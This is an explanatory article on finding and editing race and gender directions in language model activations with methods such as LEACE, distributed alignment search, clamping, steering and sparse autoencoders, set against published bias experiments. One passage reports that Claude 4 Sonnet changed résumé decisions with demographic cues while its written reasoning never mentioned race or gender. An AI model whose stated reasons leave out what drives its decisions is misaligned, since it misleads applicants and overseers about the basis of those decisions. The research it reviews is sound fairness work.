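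In another test, closer to what people usually mean by bias, they asked Qwen 1.8B what a person with a given first name does for a living. Before the edit, the answers for feminine and masculine names differed most on jobs such as nurse, doctor and software engineer. The edit narrowed most of these gaps.

### Linear erasure

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) consider an attribute removed when no linear classifier can predict it from the activations better than a constant guess. They prove that this holds exactly when every group has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because any linear score then has the same average in every group, and under the usual ways of measuring error, scores that vary around a shared average can't do better than always guessing that average.

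Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. For two groups it amounts to

h′ = h − [d · Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / d · Σ⁻¹d] d

where μ is the overall average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Ordinary erasure leaves out the two Σ⁻¹ terms. Both edits move h along d, and they differ only in how far.

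An applicant from group A at (1, −0.5) has a score of −0.5. Ordinary erasure moves her to about (−0.06, −0.18). The result of LEACE also depends on how much applicants vary. If the class coordinate has a variance of 1 within each group, the group coordinate has a variance of 0.04, and the two are uncorrelated, LEACE moves her to about (0, −0.20). This is almost the same as subtracting group A's average from her activation.

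Both edits reduce the gap between the groups' average scores from 0.6 to zero, but ordinary erasure does so by creating a gap between people of the same class. For example, two applicants of the same class, one from A at (1, 0) and one from B at (−1, 0), both start with a score of 0. After ordinary erasure, they score 0.28 and −0.28.

He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If an attribute is associated with a label, and the edited activations still have different averages for the label's two values, then the attribute groups can't have equal averages both overall and within each value. In the X-rays, LEACE equalized the overall averages in the data used to fit it. On new images, classifiers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the edit. (AUROC is the chance that a random image with a tube scores higher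 than a random image without one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The edit also lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731.

Their alternative is to erase only the differences within each diagnosis, much like matching on class in the example. This kept the diagnosis at 0.865 and hid the tubes about as well, at 0.767. The activations still contain some information about tubes overall, because a collapsed lung is itself evidence of a tube.

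An experiment by Belrose and colleagues probably shows the same problem with gender. They used LEACE to erase gender from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, as it read short biographies, then predicted each person's profession with a linear classifier. The typical gap between how often the classifier recognized a given profession for women and for men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But when they refitted the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE had equalized the average activations for women and men overall but not within each profession, so the refitted classifier could use the remaining differences.

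The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, but the later layers of a language model are not linear. He and colleagues tested LEACE on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. On new faces, linear classifiers detected the erased attribute only a little better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

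### Training a subspace on swapped inputs

The methods so far look for differences in activations and leave open whether the model uses them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start from the model's behaviour instead. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains a subspace, which is a set of one or more directions, so that an interchange intervention on it has a chosen effect. For race inferred from names, it works as follows:

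1. Choose a target applicant and a source applicant with a different name.
2. Put the source's name on the target's application and record the model's answer. This is the answer to reproduce.
3. Restore the target's own name and run the model again, but replace the part of the activation that lies in the subspace with the same part from the source.
4. Adjust the subspace to bring the two answers closer, and repeat with many pairs.

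If P is the projection onto the subspace, the swap in step 3 is

h′ = (h_target − P h_target) + P h_source

The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the two answers agree.

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why the method searches for directions instead of individual units. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes them. If we run the network on (0, 1) but replace the first unit's value with its value from a run on (1, 1), the output stays "false". It would become "true" if that unit represented only the first input. If we instead undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate and rotate back, the output becomes "true".

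Researchers also have to choose the size of the subspace. Nguyen and Tan used 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions for race. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) replaced the manual search for a size with a mask learned during training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any learnable invertible function in place of the rotation, and sets aside one part of the result for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

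Training on behaviour can give a very different direction from subtracting averages. Suppose that in the two-coordinate model an applicant's name sets both coordinates. Swapping names changes the score only through class, so a search for a single direction would find the class axis, (0, 1), which is about 73 degrees from the difference in means. A researcher could call either the "race" direction, since both come from the same names and the same model.

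Even perfect accuracy leaves some doubt about what a subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a subspace that behaved in every test as if it encoded whether the first word implied the second. Closer analysis showed that it contained separate representations of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. Likewise, a "race" subspace might represent the applicant's name rather than a classification by race and still pass every swap test.

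### What each edit asks

Once researchers have a direction, they can edit an activation in several ways. The table shows each edit applied to the applicant at (1, −0.5), using the unmatched direction u.

| Edit | New activation | New score | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | h + cu, here with c = −1 | −0.21 | How does the output respond to a push of fixed size? |
| Erasing | h − (u · h)u | −0.18 | What does the model decide without this component? |
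| Clamping | h − (u · h − b)u, where b is the midpoint of the groups' average projections | −0.18 | What if every applicant were halfway between the groups? |
| Averaging | The same, but b is the average projection in a batch of applicants | −0.18 if the batch is balanced | What if every applicant were typical of this batch? |
| Swapping | The same, but b is another applicant's projection, here group B's average | 0.12 | What if this component came from someone else? |
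| Matching distributions | The corresponding point among group B's activations | 0.10 | Which member of B is this applicant's counterpart? |

If the employer hires anyone with a score above zero, this applicant is still rejected after erasing but hired after swapping. So "removing race did not change the decision" and "changing race did" could both be accurate reports about the same model and applicant.

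Cyberey and colleagues scale the edit by the activation's projection onto the direction, replacing h with h + λ(u · h)u. Setting λ to −1 gives ordinary erasure, and setting it to −2 reverses the sign of the projection. Scaling the edit this way changes strongly gendered inputs more than mildly gendered ones, whereas adding a fixed vector shifts them all by the same amount.

The measured effect can also depend heavily on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues measured how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, by erasing that information at every layer. They fitted the edits one layer at a time, because each edit changes what the next layer receives. Llama 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that also equalizes the group averages. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69. Both results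 show that the model uses parts of speech, but the increase in error was more than twice as large with the older method, probably because it damages other information.

### Matching whole distributions

Two groups can have the same average activation and still differ in how their activations spread out, so some methods match the spread as well. One of them uses the formula

h′ = μ_B + M(h − μ_A)

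where μ_A and μ_B are the group averages and M is a matrix that gives group A's edited activations the same covariance as group B's. If the two covariances are already equal, M has no effect, and our applicant moves from (1, −0.5) to (−1, 0.1). She keeps her position relative to her group's average. Swapping in B's average projection instead erases the part of her position that lies along u, which is why her score is slightly different.

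In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues applied this edit to GPT-2-XL to turn 250 biographies of men into biographies of women. When they reused the random draws behind the original text, the person's most likely profession changed in 40 percent of cases. With their own method, which favours continuations that fit the original profession, it changed in 4 percent. Both methods edit the activations in the same way, so the lower figure doesn't show that the gender edit itself is cleaner.

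Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, goes further and tries to match the distributions completely. Each group gets its own reversible map, f_A or f_B, into a shared space where the groups look the same. Stopping there erases the attribute. Going back out through the other group's map gives a counterfactual:

h′ = f_B⁻¹(f_A(h))

Infinitely many pairs of maps satisfy this requirement. Suppose class has a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution in both groups, and the two distributions differ only in their averages. One map sends each member of A to the member of B with the same rank in class. Another reverses the order, sending the best-off member of A to the worst-off member of B. Both maps reproduce B's distribution exactly and, as Silva found with counterfactual fairness, no data can determine which is right for a particular person. Saillenfest deals with this by assumption, preferring maps that stay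 close to a straight shift from one group's average to the other's.

Saillenfest tested the edits on 628 short biographies, using a program that turns edited activations back into text. Adding the difference in means produced gendered words of the intended gender 46 percent of the time. Matching averages and covariances raised this to 65 percent, and the new method raised it to 85 percent. The decoded texts also changed in other ways. In one biography, a man with a degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina became a woman with a degree from Mercyhurst in South Carolina and a doctorate from "Eric University in Pennsylvania".

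Saillenfest argues that the simpler edits preserve more of the wording mainly because they change too little. This is plausible, since they often leave "he" unchanged. But in a control, a program swapped the gendered words in the original biography before the model read it. The decoded texts then had the intended gender 98 percent of the time and matched the swapped biography much more closely, with a word-overlap score of 79 out of 100, compared with 33 for the new method. So changing someone's gender does not require changing where they went to college, and most of the extra changes are off-target effects.

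### Neutral values and unusual activations

Clamping is less impartial than it sounds, because somebody has to choose the "neutral" point where it puts everyone. In the two-coordinate example, clamping everyone to any single value gives the groups equal average scores, but the value determines how high those scores are. At the midpoint, both groups average 0. At group B's average projection, both average 0.30, and at group A's, both average −0.30. With a fixed cutoff for hiring, these three choices would lead to quite different numbers of hires, even though none leaves an average gap between the groups.

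Using a batch average involves the same choice, but less visibly. If four-fifths of the batch is from group A, the target moves towards A, and our applicant's new score is −0.36 instead of −0.18. With more than two groups, there may be no obvious midpoint.

The neutral point can also move when the type of text changes. Cyberey and colleagues applied the gender direction they had computed for Qwen 1.8B to sentences with a missing pronoun. The projections still tracked the model's preference for "he" or "she", with a correlation of 0.82, but most were on the female side of zero, even for sentences where the model preferred "he". Stronger steering did not help. They got better results after subtracting the average activation of a third of the new sentences, which in effect moved the neutral point to the middle of the new data.

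Setting a projection to zero is even riskier, because zero may be far from any activation the model normally produces. Suppose we add 5 to everyone's group coordinate in the example, which leaves the difference between the groups unchanged. Clamping to the midpoint still gives our applicant a score of −0.18. Setting the projection to zero moves her from (6, −0.5) to about (0.36, 1.19), so her group coordinate is far below either group's average and her score is well above either group's average score.

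Something like this may explain why Karvonen and Marks found that setting the projections to zero left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, while clamping to the midpoint worked. Removing too many dimensions carries a similar risk. When Nguyen and Tan removed their race subspace in a hiring task, Gemma rejected every applicant, as it did when they removed a random subspace of equal size. Measured bias fell to zero in both cases because nobody was hired. An edit to a random direction or subspace of the same size is therefore a useful control.

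### How reliable steering is

Even a direction that works on average can fail for particular inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this by adding a difference in means to steer Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier research with these questions had found that steering worked well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others, and sometimes pushed individual answers the wrong way.

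Two measurements on the contrast set helped predict how well steering would work. One is how closely the differences within individual pairs align with their average direction, and the other is how well the two sides of the set separate along that direction. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Braun also computed directions for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The directions were distinct but worked about equally well overall. If the same is true of race, a successful edit along one "race" direction is weak evidence that the model has only one such direction.

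Researchers could make the same checks on pairs of names. Suppose the names in half of the pairs differ only in group, with a difference of (2, 0), and those in the other half also differ in class, with a difference of (2, −1.2). The average is again (2, −0.6), so moving an applicant from A to B by this amount raises the score by 0.6. Replacing the name would leave the score unchanged for half of the applicants and raise it by 1.2 for the others, so the edit matches the average effect of replacement but not the effect for any individual applicant.

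## Whether one race direction covers names, dialect, colleges and stated race

An edit that matches the average effect of changing names can still fail when a model infers an applicant's race from something else. A direction that represents race should work whichever cue reveals race, while one that represents something narrower, such as the effect of certain names, should stop working when the cue changes. Researchers have tested this in admissions, hiring and criminal trials, with conflicting results.

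### A subspace trained on names

Nguyen and Tan wrote short university applications, each listing a first name, a grade-point average, and the number of campus clubs and strong recommendation letters, and asked Gemma 2B for a "Yes" or "No". They used 100 names for each of four groups. Gemma admitted 62 percent of applicants with white names, 58 percent with Asian names, 52 percent with Latino names and 50 percent with Black names.

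To measure bias on individual applications, they combined each set of qualifications with a name from each of the four groups, counted "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, and took the standard deviation of the four answers. The bias score is the average of these standard deviations, multiplied by 100. An application contributes 0 if all four names get the same answer, about 43 if one name gets a different answer, and 50 if the answers split two and two. Gemma scored 13.54, so changing the name changed the answer on between 27 and 31 percent of applications. Telling the model not to discriminate raised the score to 19.60, and adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised it to 23.07.

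They then used distributed alignment search to train a 500-dimensional "race subspace". In one training example, Scott applies to Harvard with a 3.46 average, eight clubs and two letters, and Gemma admits him. If his name is changed to Deandre, Gemma rejects him. Copying the subspace's contents into Scott's activation from another application, by a Deandre with much weaker grades, should also make Gemma reject Scott. This worked best at the last token of the prompt, in layer 10.

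So the training defines the subspace by how names affect decisions. The subspace can't just contain the other applicant's answer, which would often be wrong because the two applicants have different qualifications. But a subspace that encoded only how much a name helps or hurts would pass the test just as well as one that encoded race. Some swaps also change more than race, such as one that replaces Gustavo with Mei and probably changes the applicant's apparent gender.

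Averaging the contents of the subspace over a batch of applicants cut Gemma's admissions bias score from 13.54 to 5.75. Gemma then admitted 63 percent of applicants with Black names and 57.5 percent of those with white names, so a 12-point gap favoring white names became a 5-point gap favoring Black names. A subspace trained separately on hiring cut the hiring score from 8.55 to 5.31. The method did worse on Llama 3.2 3B, where it lowered the admissions score from 14.20 to 9.58 but raised the hiring score from 26.79 to 37.84.

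Nguyen and Tan next applied subspaces trained in one setting to another. The table gives Gemma's bias scores, along with two controls.

| Subspace trained on | Applied to | No edit | Averaging in the race subspace | Removing a random subspace | Averaging the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, admissions | Names, hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95 | 20.67 |
| Names, in sentences | Names, in a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 6.52 | 15.19 |
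| Names, in a bulleted list | Names, in sentences | 10.94 | 6.44 | 11.99 | 7.31 |
| Names | Stated race | 22.32 | 4.83 | 23.03 | 5.05 |
| Stated race | Names | 12.04 | 4.41 | 17.36 | 20.71 |

The scores need to be read alongside the acceptance rates. With the bulleted list, averaging lowered the score to 3.11 mainly because Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 41 to under 4 percent. Nguyen and Tan describe the change of format as seemingly innocuous. But the list prompt also gave the university's acceptance rate as 20 percent instead of 1 percent and left out an instruction to be very selective, so the failure may have had little to do with the bullet points.

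They count the move from admissions to hiring as a success because the score fell to 2.67 and acceptance rose by only 4 points. But removing a random subspace as a control came close to that result, with a score of 3.95 and a 6-point rise in acceptance.

This is not very surprising, because a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space contains, on average, about a quarter of the squared length of any direction. Removing it will therefore disturb almost anything the model represents. A fairer control would average the contents of a random subspace instead of removing them, but Nguyen and Tan don't report one.

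When applications left out the name and stated the applicant's race in a sentence, Gemma admitted 57 percent of Black applicants and 19 percent of white ones. With names, white applicants had done best. Averaging in the name-trained subspace narrowed the differences in the stated-race applications, but only about as much as averaging the whole activation did. A subspace trained on stated race did transfer to names and clearly beat both controls, but it also raised acceptance by 12 points.

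One possible explanation is that a name activates only part of what a stated race activates. A subspace trained on names would then miss whatever makes Gemma reject applicants described as white.

### From names to colleges

Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and deliberately took their directions from text unlike the résumés they would test. They used 116 short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit that used names to signal race. They averaged activations over every token, then clamped race and gender together at every token and in every layer.

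The gaps to be removed reached 12 percentage points in interview rates. Adding Meta's description of its culture produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and deleting the phrases about diversity made little difference. The models' explanations did not help detect these gaps. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic cues changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

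Only the open models could be edited. The table shows the rate at which they recommended Black-coded candidates minus the rate for white-coded candidates, in percentage points, averaged over four versions of the warning against bias. A negative number means they favoured white-coded candidates.

| Model | Names, no edit | Names, edited | Colleges, no edit | Colleges, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
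| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

After the edit, all the averages are below 2.5 points, though with one version of the warning Gemma 3 12B favoured Georgetown and Emory over Howard and Morehouse by 4.5 points.

Karvonen and Marks regard the college result as their best evidence that the models infer race from colleges. The results from the unedited models already support this, because the models preferred Howard and Morehouse to Georgetown and Emory, and prestige would presumably have led to the opposite preference. Region is also an unlikely explanation, because each historically Black college has a counterpart in the same city.

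Clamping a direction shrinks any gap that depends on it, whatever the direction represents, so the edit gives less evidence than it seems to that the direction represents race. A direction computed from names could represent class or prestige as well as race.

The results for Gemma 3 12B are some evidence that the edit did more than remove race. The edit raised the model's recommendation rate from 50 to 70 percent for Georgetown and Emory applicants, and from 58 to 68 percent for Howard and Morehouse applicants. Removing a preference for Black candidates should not raise both rates so much. The model's score on a general knowledge test also fell by 3.7 points, the largest drop among the four models.

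On the other hand, the remaining gap of 2.1 points is roughly what one would expect if the edit removed a racial preference and left a small preference for prestigious colleges. With names, where college prestige played no part, the same edit left almost no gap. The difference between the two remaining gaps is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that the direction contains race and little prestige.

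A direct test would be to apply the race edit to two mostly white colleges that differ in prestige. If the gap between them also shrank, the direction would contain prestige. Karvonen and Marks do not report results from editing race without gender, which matters because Morehouse is a men's college, or from clamping a random direction as a control.

### Dialect and stated race in a simulated trial

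The judicial task in Cyberey and colleagues' 2026 audit comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). A model decides whether to convict a defendant when the only evidence is something the defendant said. The 2024 study found that language models' overt statements about African Americans differ from their associations with African American English.

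Cyberey and colleagues used 500 pairs of texts, one in African American English and one in mainstream white English, and asked the models for each verdict five times. In another version, they also stated whether the speaker was Black or white. They then removed the race labels and steered the models with two vectors. They computed one from texts in the two dialects and the other from texts in which people wrote as themselves or as someone of another race.

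The table gives the change in conviction rates, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black-coded speakers.

| Model | Dialect | Stated race | Steering with the dialect vector | Steering with the identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
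| Saul 7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

In all four models, stating that a speaker is Black lowers convictions, but steering towards "Black" raises them. Even steering with the vector computed from dialect has the opposite effect to dialect itself in three of the four.

The columns use different scales. The steering figures are slopes, the change per unit of steering. Cyberey and colleagues scaled the vectors so that one unit runs roughly from neutral to the point where a model would be certain that the speaker is Black. Going from "white" to "Black" takes two units, which doubles the effect. A sentence in African American English probably moves a model much less than one unit. The different scales can explain why steering has a larger effect than dialect, but not why the signs differ.

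Cyberey and colleagues think steering reveals a dependence on race that tests with prompts miss, and they offer three kinds of evidence. One is that the two race vectors are similar in the general-purpose models, with cosine similarities of 0.84, 0.68 and 0.70. Unrelated directions would have far lower similarities in so many dimensions. The two vectors' effects on convictions also have the same sign. But in Saul, a model built for legal work, the vectors come from different layers and their effects differ by a factor of four.

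This agreement is some evidence, but it results partly from the method. Both vectors weight each text by the model's guess about race, so both should pick up whatever drives that guess. Both also come from first-person writing, so their agreement doesn't show that either would match a vector computed from names or stated race. In the admissions task, the two vectors had effects in opposite directions in Llama, −0.15 and 0.25 points, though both effects are tiny.

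Their evidence from names is stronger, but it concerns gender. They took names from US birth records, measured how far each lay along the gender vector, and compared this with the share of babies with that name who were girls. The correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.82, although the vector came from stereotyped sentences rather than names. They then added names to loan applications. With strongly gendered names, Llama's predicted rate of bad credit was 4.26 points lower for women than for men, close to the steering slope of −5.11. Stating the applicant's gender produced a difference of only 0.69 points.

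The same pattern is sharper in a finance model. Stating that an applicant was a woman raised its predictions of bad credit by 1.10 points, while feminine names and steering both lowered them. This supports the view that a stated label triggers an extra response. For race, names and steering disagreed in the admissions task. Ministral slightly favoured Black applicants whether a name or a label indicated their race, but steering towards "Black" lowered its acceptance rate by more than a point.

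The last kind of evidence uses Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in a model's output comes from one input. For an input xᵢ and output y, the index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

If credit history has an index of 0.33, it accounts for a third of the variation in predicted credit risk. Steering along gender changed the largest indices by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating gender and 0.07 for adding names. Steering along race in the admissions task had slightly larger effects, such as lowering the index for grades in Ministral from 0.63 to 0.58.

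Stable indices can't show that steering changes only gender or race. If steering also made every applicant seem less trustworthy by the same amount, it would add a constant to every prediction and leave the indices unchanged.

### Different cues as different treatments

The conflicting signs make sense if dialect, a stated label and steering are three different treatments. If their effects in Llama add up, and stating race moves the model along the whole length of the dialect vector, the vector would account for 2 × 3.21 = 6.4 points more convictions of Black speakers. The total effect is 14.4 points fewer, so something else would have to account for about 20.9 points fewer, perhaps a response learned in training against open racial bias.

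Researchers could test this account by erasing the vector's component while the prompt states the speaker's race. If the account is right, the gap should grow from 14.4 to about 20.9 points, so removing "race" would make the model treat Black and white speakers less equally.

A much larger test of prompts suggests that cues often differ in this way. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for medical, legal or salary advice. They signalled race with names, dialect, earlier conversations or a stated label. For each cue, they measured how adding it changed the answer to each question, then correlated these changes across cues.

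Changes produced by different lists of Black names correlated at 0.99. Changes from names and stated race labels correlated at 0.84, but those from dialect correlated with those from the other cues at only 0.49. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced significant racial gaps in opposite directions.

Some of the correlations may reflect the prompt format. Names and labels both appeared in a note about the user placed before the question, while dialect changed the question itself. Any effect of adding a note would make names and labels look more alike than they are. The reversals are better evidence because they compare Black and white versions of the same cue. For dialect, though, the "white" version was the original question in standard English.

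Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 identified users who stated they were Black more than 99 percent of the time, but guessed "Black" from dialect only 14.5 and 9.7 percent of the time. OLMo 2 7B never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models'. OLMo may have been responding to informal grammar, but a model can also represent race without reporting it when asked, so its guesses don't prove that race played no part.

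Other results from the same study support a shared variable. In seven of the nine combinations, the race a model guessed helped predict its advice, more strongly than the race the cue was meant to signal. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, likewise found that six cues had highly correlated effects overall in seven models, though the choice of cue could still change conclusions about bias.

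In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) compared how three models represent stated and implied race. They used clinical notes that either stated a patient's race or implied it, for instance by mentioning an interpreter or a country of birth. For each kind of note, they trained a linear classifier and found the neurons whose output pointed in the classifier's direction. The two sets of neurons overlapped only partly. The neurons for stated race were linked to words such as "Asian" and "African", while those for implied race were linked to places such as Russia, Haiti and Vietnam.

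They then asked the models to guess patients' race from the hints alone. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients Asian. Reversing the neurons found from stated race corrected about 80 percent of these errors. This worked better than reversing the neurons found from hints, even though the notes contained only hints. The result matches Nguyen and Tan's finding that a subspace trained on stated race transfers to names. But the task required the models to name a race, and these neurons help produce racial words, so they might matter less in a hiring decision.

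### Why the studies disagree about transfer

Cyberey and colleagues contrast their results with those of Nguyen and Tan and say their own method works across tasks. The studies differ in so many ways that their results hardly contradict each other.

| Study | Where the edit acts | Dimensions edited | What counts as transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tan | Last token, one layer | 500 | The gap shrinks more than with control edits, and acceptance stays similar |
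| Karvonen and Marks | Every token, every layer | One for race, one for gender | The gap nearly disappears |
| Cyberey and colleagues | Every token, one layer | One | Vectors from different texts have similar effects |

Where the edit acts probably matters most. The last token comes just before the answer, so its activation depends heavily on how the prompt asks the question. A subspace trained there to reproduce decisions can easily overfit to one prompt. Gemma's admissions and hiring prompts have almost the same wording, which may be why the subspace transferred between them better than from sentences to a list. Karvonen and Marks averaged over every token of many scenarios, so prompt-specific features were more likely to cancel out. They also used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, compared with 2 or 3 billion for Nguyen and Tan, and larger models may represent race more consistently.

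Reproducing a name swap is also a harder test than closing a gap, because the edit has to put the right information in place rather than just disturb part of what carries the gap. In Nguyen and Tan's results, editing a subspace trained on hiring cut the admissions bias score from 11.91 to 8.32, although swapping the subspace's contents between applicants predicted the effect of a name swap little better than chance. Karvonen and Marks closed gaps but did not try to turn one group's decisions into another's, so their directions might fail the harder test too.

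Cyberey and colleagues set another standard. Similar effects from two vectors show that the measurement is repeatable, but they don't show that it measures the effect of race as conveyed by any prompt. In the trials, the effects of steering matched those of dialect in only one model and those of stated race in none.

The studies also tested different pairs of cues. Karvonen and Marks tested transfer from names to colleges, but not dialect or stated race. Nguyen and Tan tested transfer both ways between names and stated race, and it worked only one way. These results are compatible with a model that has a shared representation of race, which most cues activate to some degree, and separate responses to particular cues. Researchers could test this by computing a direction from each of the four cues in one model and applying each direction to all four. If the model represented race as a single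 variable, a direction computed from names would change decisions about stated race as much as a direction computed from stated race does.

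## Whether group recognition can be separated from stereotypes

Researchers who try to reduce a model's bias usually want to remove stereotypes, such as the expectation that a nurse will be a woman, while keeping the model's ability to recognize race and gender. A translation program has to identify a grandmother as a woman, and a program that looks for discrimination has to detect when an employer rejects everyone with a Black-sounding name. That goal is achievable only if an edit can change the stereotypes without changing recognition.

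### Gender in word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried this separation on word vectors from Google News text. Word vectors are fixed lists of numbers that represent single words. The researchers took ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and used the main direction in which the pairs differ as the gender direction.

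They also asked people for words that have a gender by definition, such as "waitress", and for words with stereotyped associations, such as "sewing". Whether a word was closer to "she" or "he" matched the expected gender for 92 percent of the definitional words and 89 percent of the stereotyped ones. The difference between "she" and "he" therefore reflects definitions and stereotypes about equally well and does not separate them.

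The researchers had to supply that distinction themselves. They used dictionary definitions and their own judgement to list 218 words that have a gender by definition, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 words in a vocabulary of three million. They kept the component along the gender direction in these words, removed it from all the others, and then rescaled the vectors to length one. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" would be equally close to both. They admit that the list is partly subjective. For example, some congregations have female rabbis, and "nursing" can mean either a profession or breastfeeding.

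The edit seemed to work. Human judges rated 19 percent of the top 150 "she–he" analogies as stereotyped before the edit and 6 percent after it. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and the vectors did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that most of the pattern remained. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", excluding words that are gendered by definition, and had a program sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leanings for 99.9 percent of the words when the program used the original vectors, and for 92.5 percent when it used the edited ones. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver"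 and "teacher".

This happens because the edit removes one dimension out of 300, and words that appear in similar contexts stay similar in the other 299. Some of the remaining similarity may not reflect gender. The male-leaning words included "teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery", which would probably cluster anyway because they are about sport. But a program that screens résumés could still use such words to favour men, which is the danger that worries Gonen and Goldberg. They conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

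### Names and professions in Gemma

A language model computes a new activation for "nurse" in every sentence, so nobody can give it a fixed list of words to spare. Many researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite an activation h as a sum of components called features:

h ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each w is a feature's direction, and each z measures how active that feature is. An autoencoder may have many thousands of features, but only a few are active on any one token. It learns the features without labels, and researchers name each one afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. They remove a feature by setting its z to zero.

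Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used such features to test whether Gemma 2 9B could lose its stereotypes about professions and still recognize names. They gave the model lists of eight words and told it to write a race or a gender after each one. For 400 names they had a correct label, and the unedited model gave the right race 94.9 percent of the time and the right gender 87.3 percent of the time. For 41 professions, such as engineer and janitor, there is no correct label, and they counted any departure from an even split as bias. If P(c) is the share of answers that assign a profession to race c, the bias score is

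KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / ¼)

averaged over the professions. It is zero if the model spreads a profession evenly over the four races and highest if it always gives the same race.

They chose the features to remove in two ways. Attribution estimates how much a feature contributes to the label that the model writes:

log p(label) − log p(label | do(z = 0))

Correlation picks features that tend to be active when the model's answer is a particular group. Shan and Mueller used each method to pick the top 100 features in each layer. They also tried two subsets, the features that both methods picked and those that only attribution picked. The table gives the results for race.

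| Task used to choose features | Method | Name accuracy | Bias score for professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Names | Both | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Names | Attribution only | 93.1% | 0.615 |
| Professions | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| Professions | Both | 94.6% | 0.911 |
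| Professions | Attribution only | 94.5% | 0.653 |

The best edit cut the bias score by 34.2 percent and lowered accuracy on names by only 2.1 percent. The edit that most harmed name recognition lowered accuracy by 14.5 percent. It also raised the bias score by 11.1 percent in the full results, although Shan and Mueller describe it as bringing "minimal bias improvement". Removing the features that both methods had picked using the name task nearly doubled the bias score.

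Even the best edit did not help with every profession. The score fell by 1.45 for sheriffs and 1.27 for engineers, but rose by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters. Each profession appeared only eight times, so a change in one or two answers could account for the rises.

For gender, the best edit based on names and attribution raised accuracy from 87.3 to 88.0 percent and lowered the bias score from 0.686 to 0.644, a 6.1 percent reduction. Shan and Mueller regard gender as the easier case because accuracy did not fall. But the scores of nearly all professions stayed the same, and an edit that changes so little is unlikely to harm recognition.

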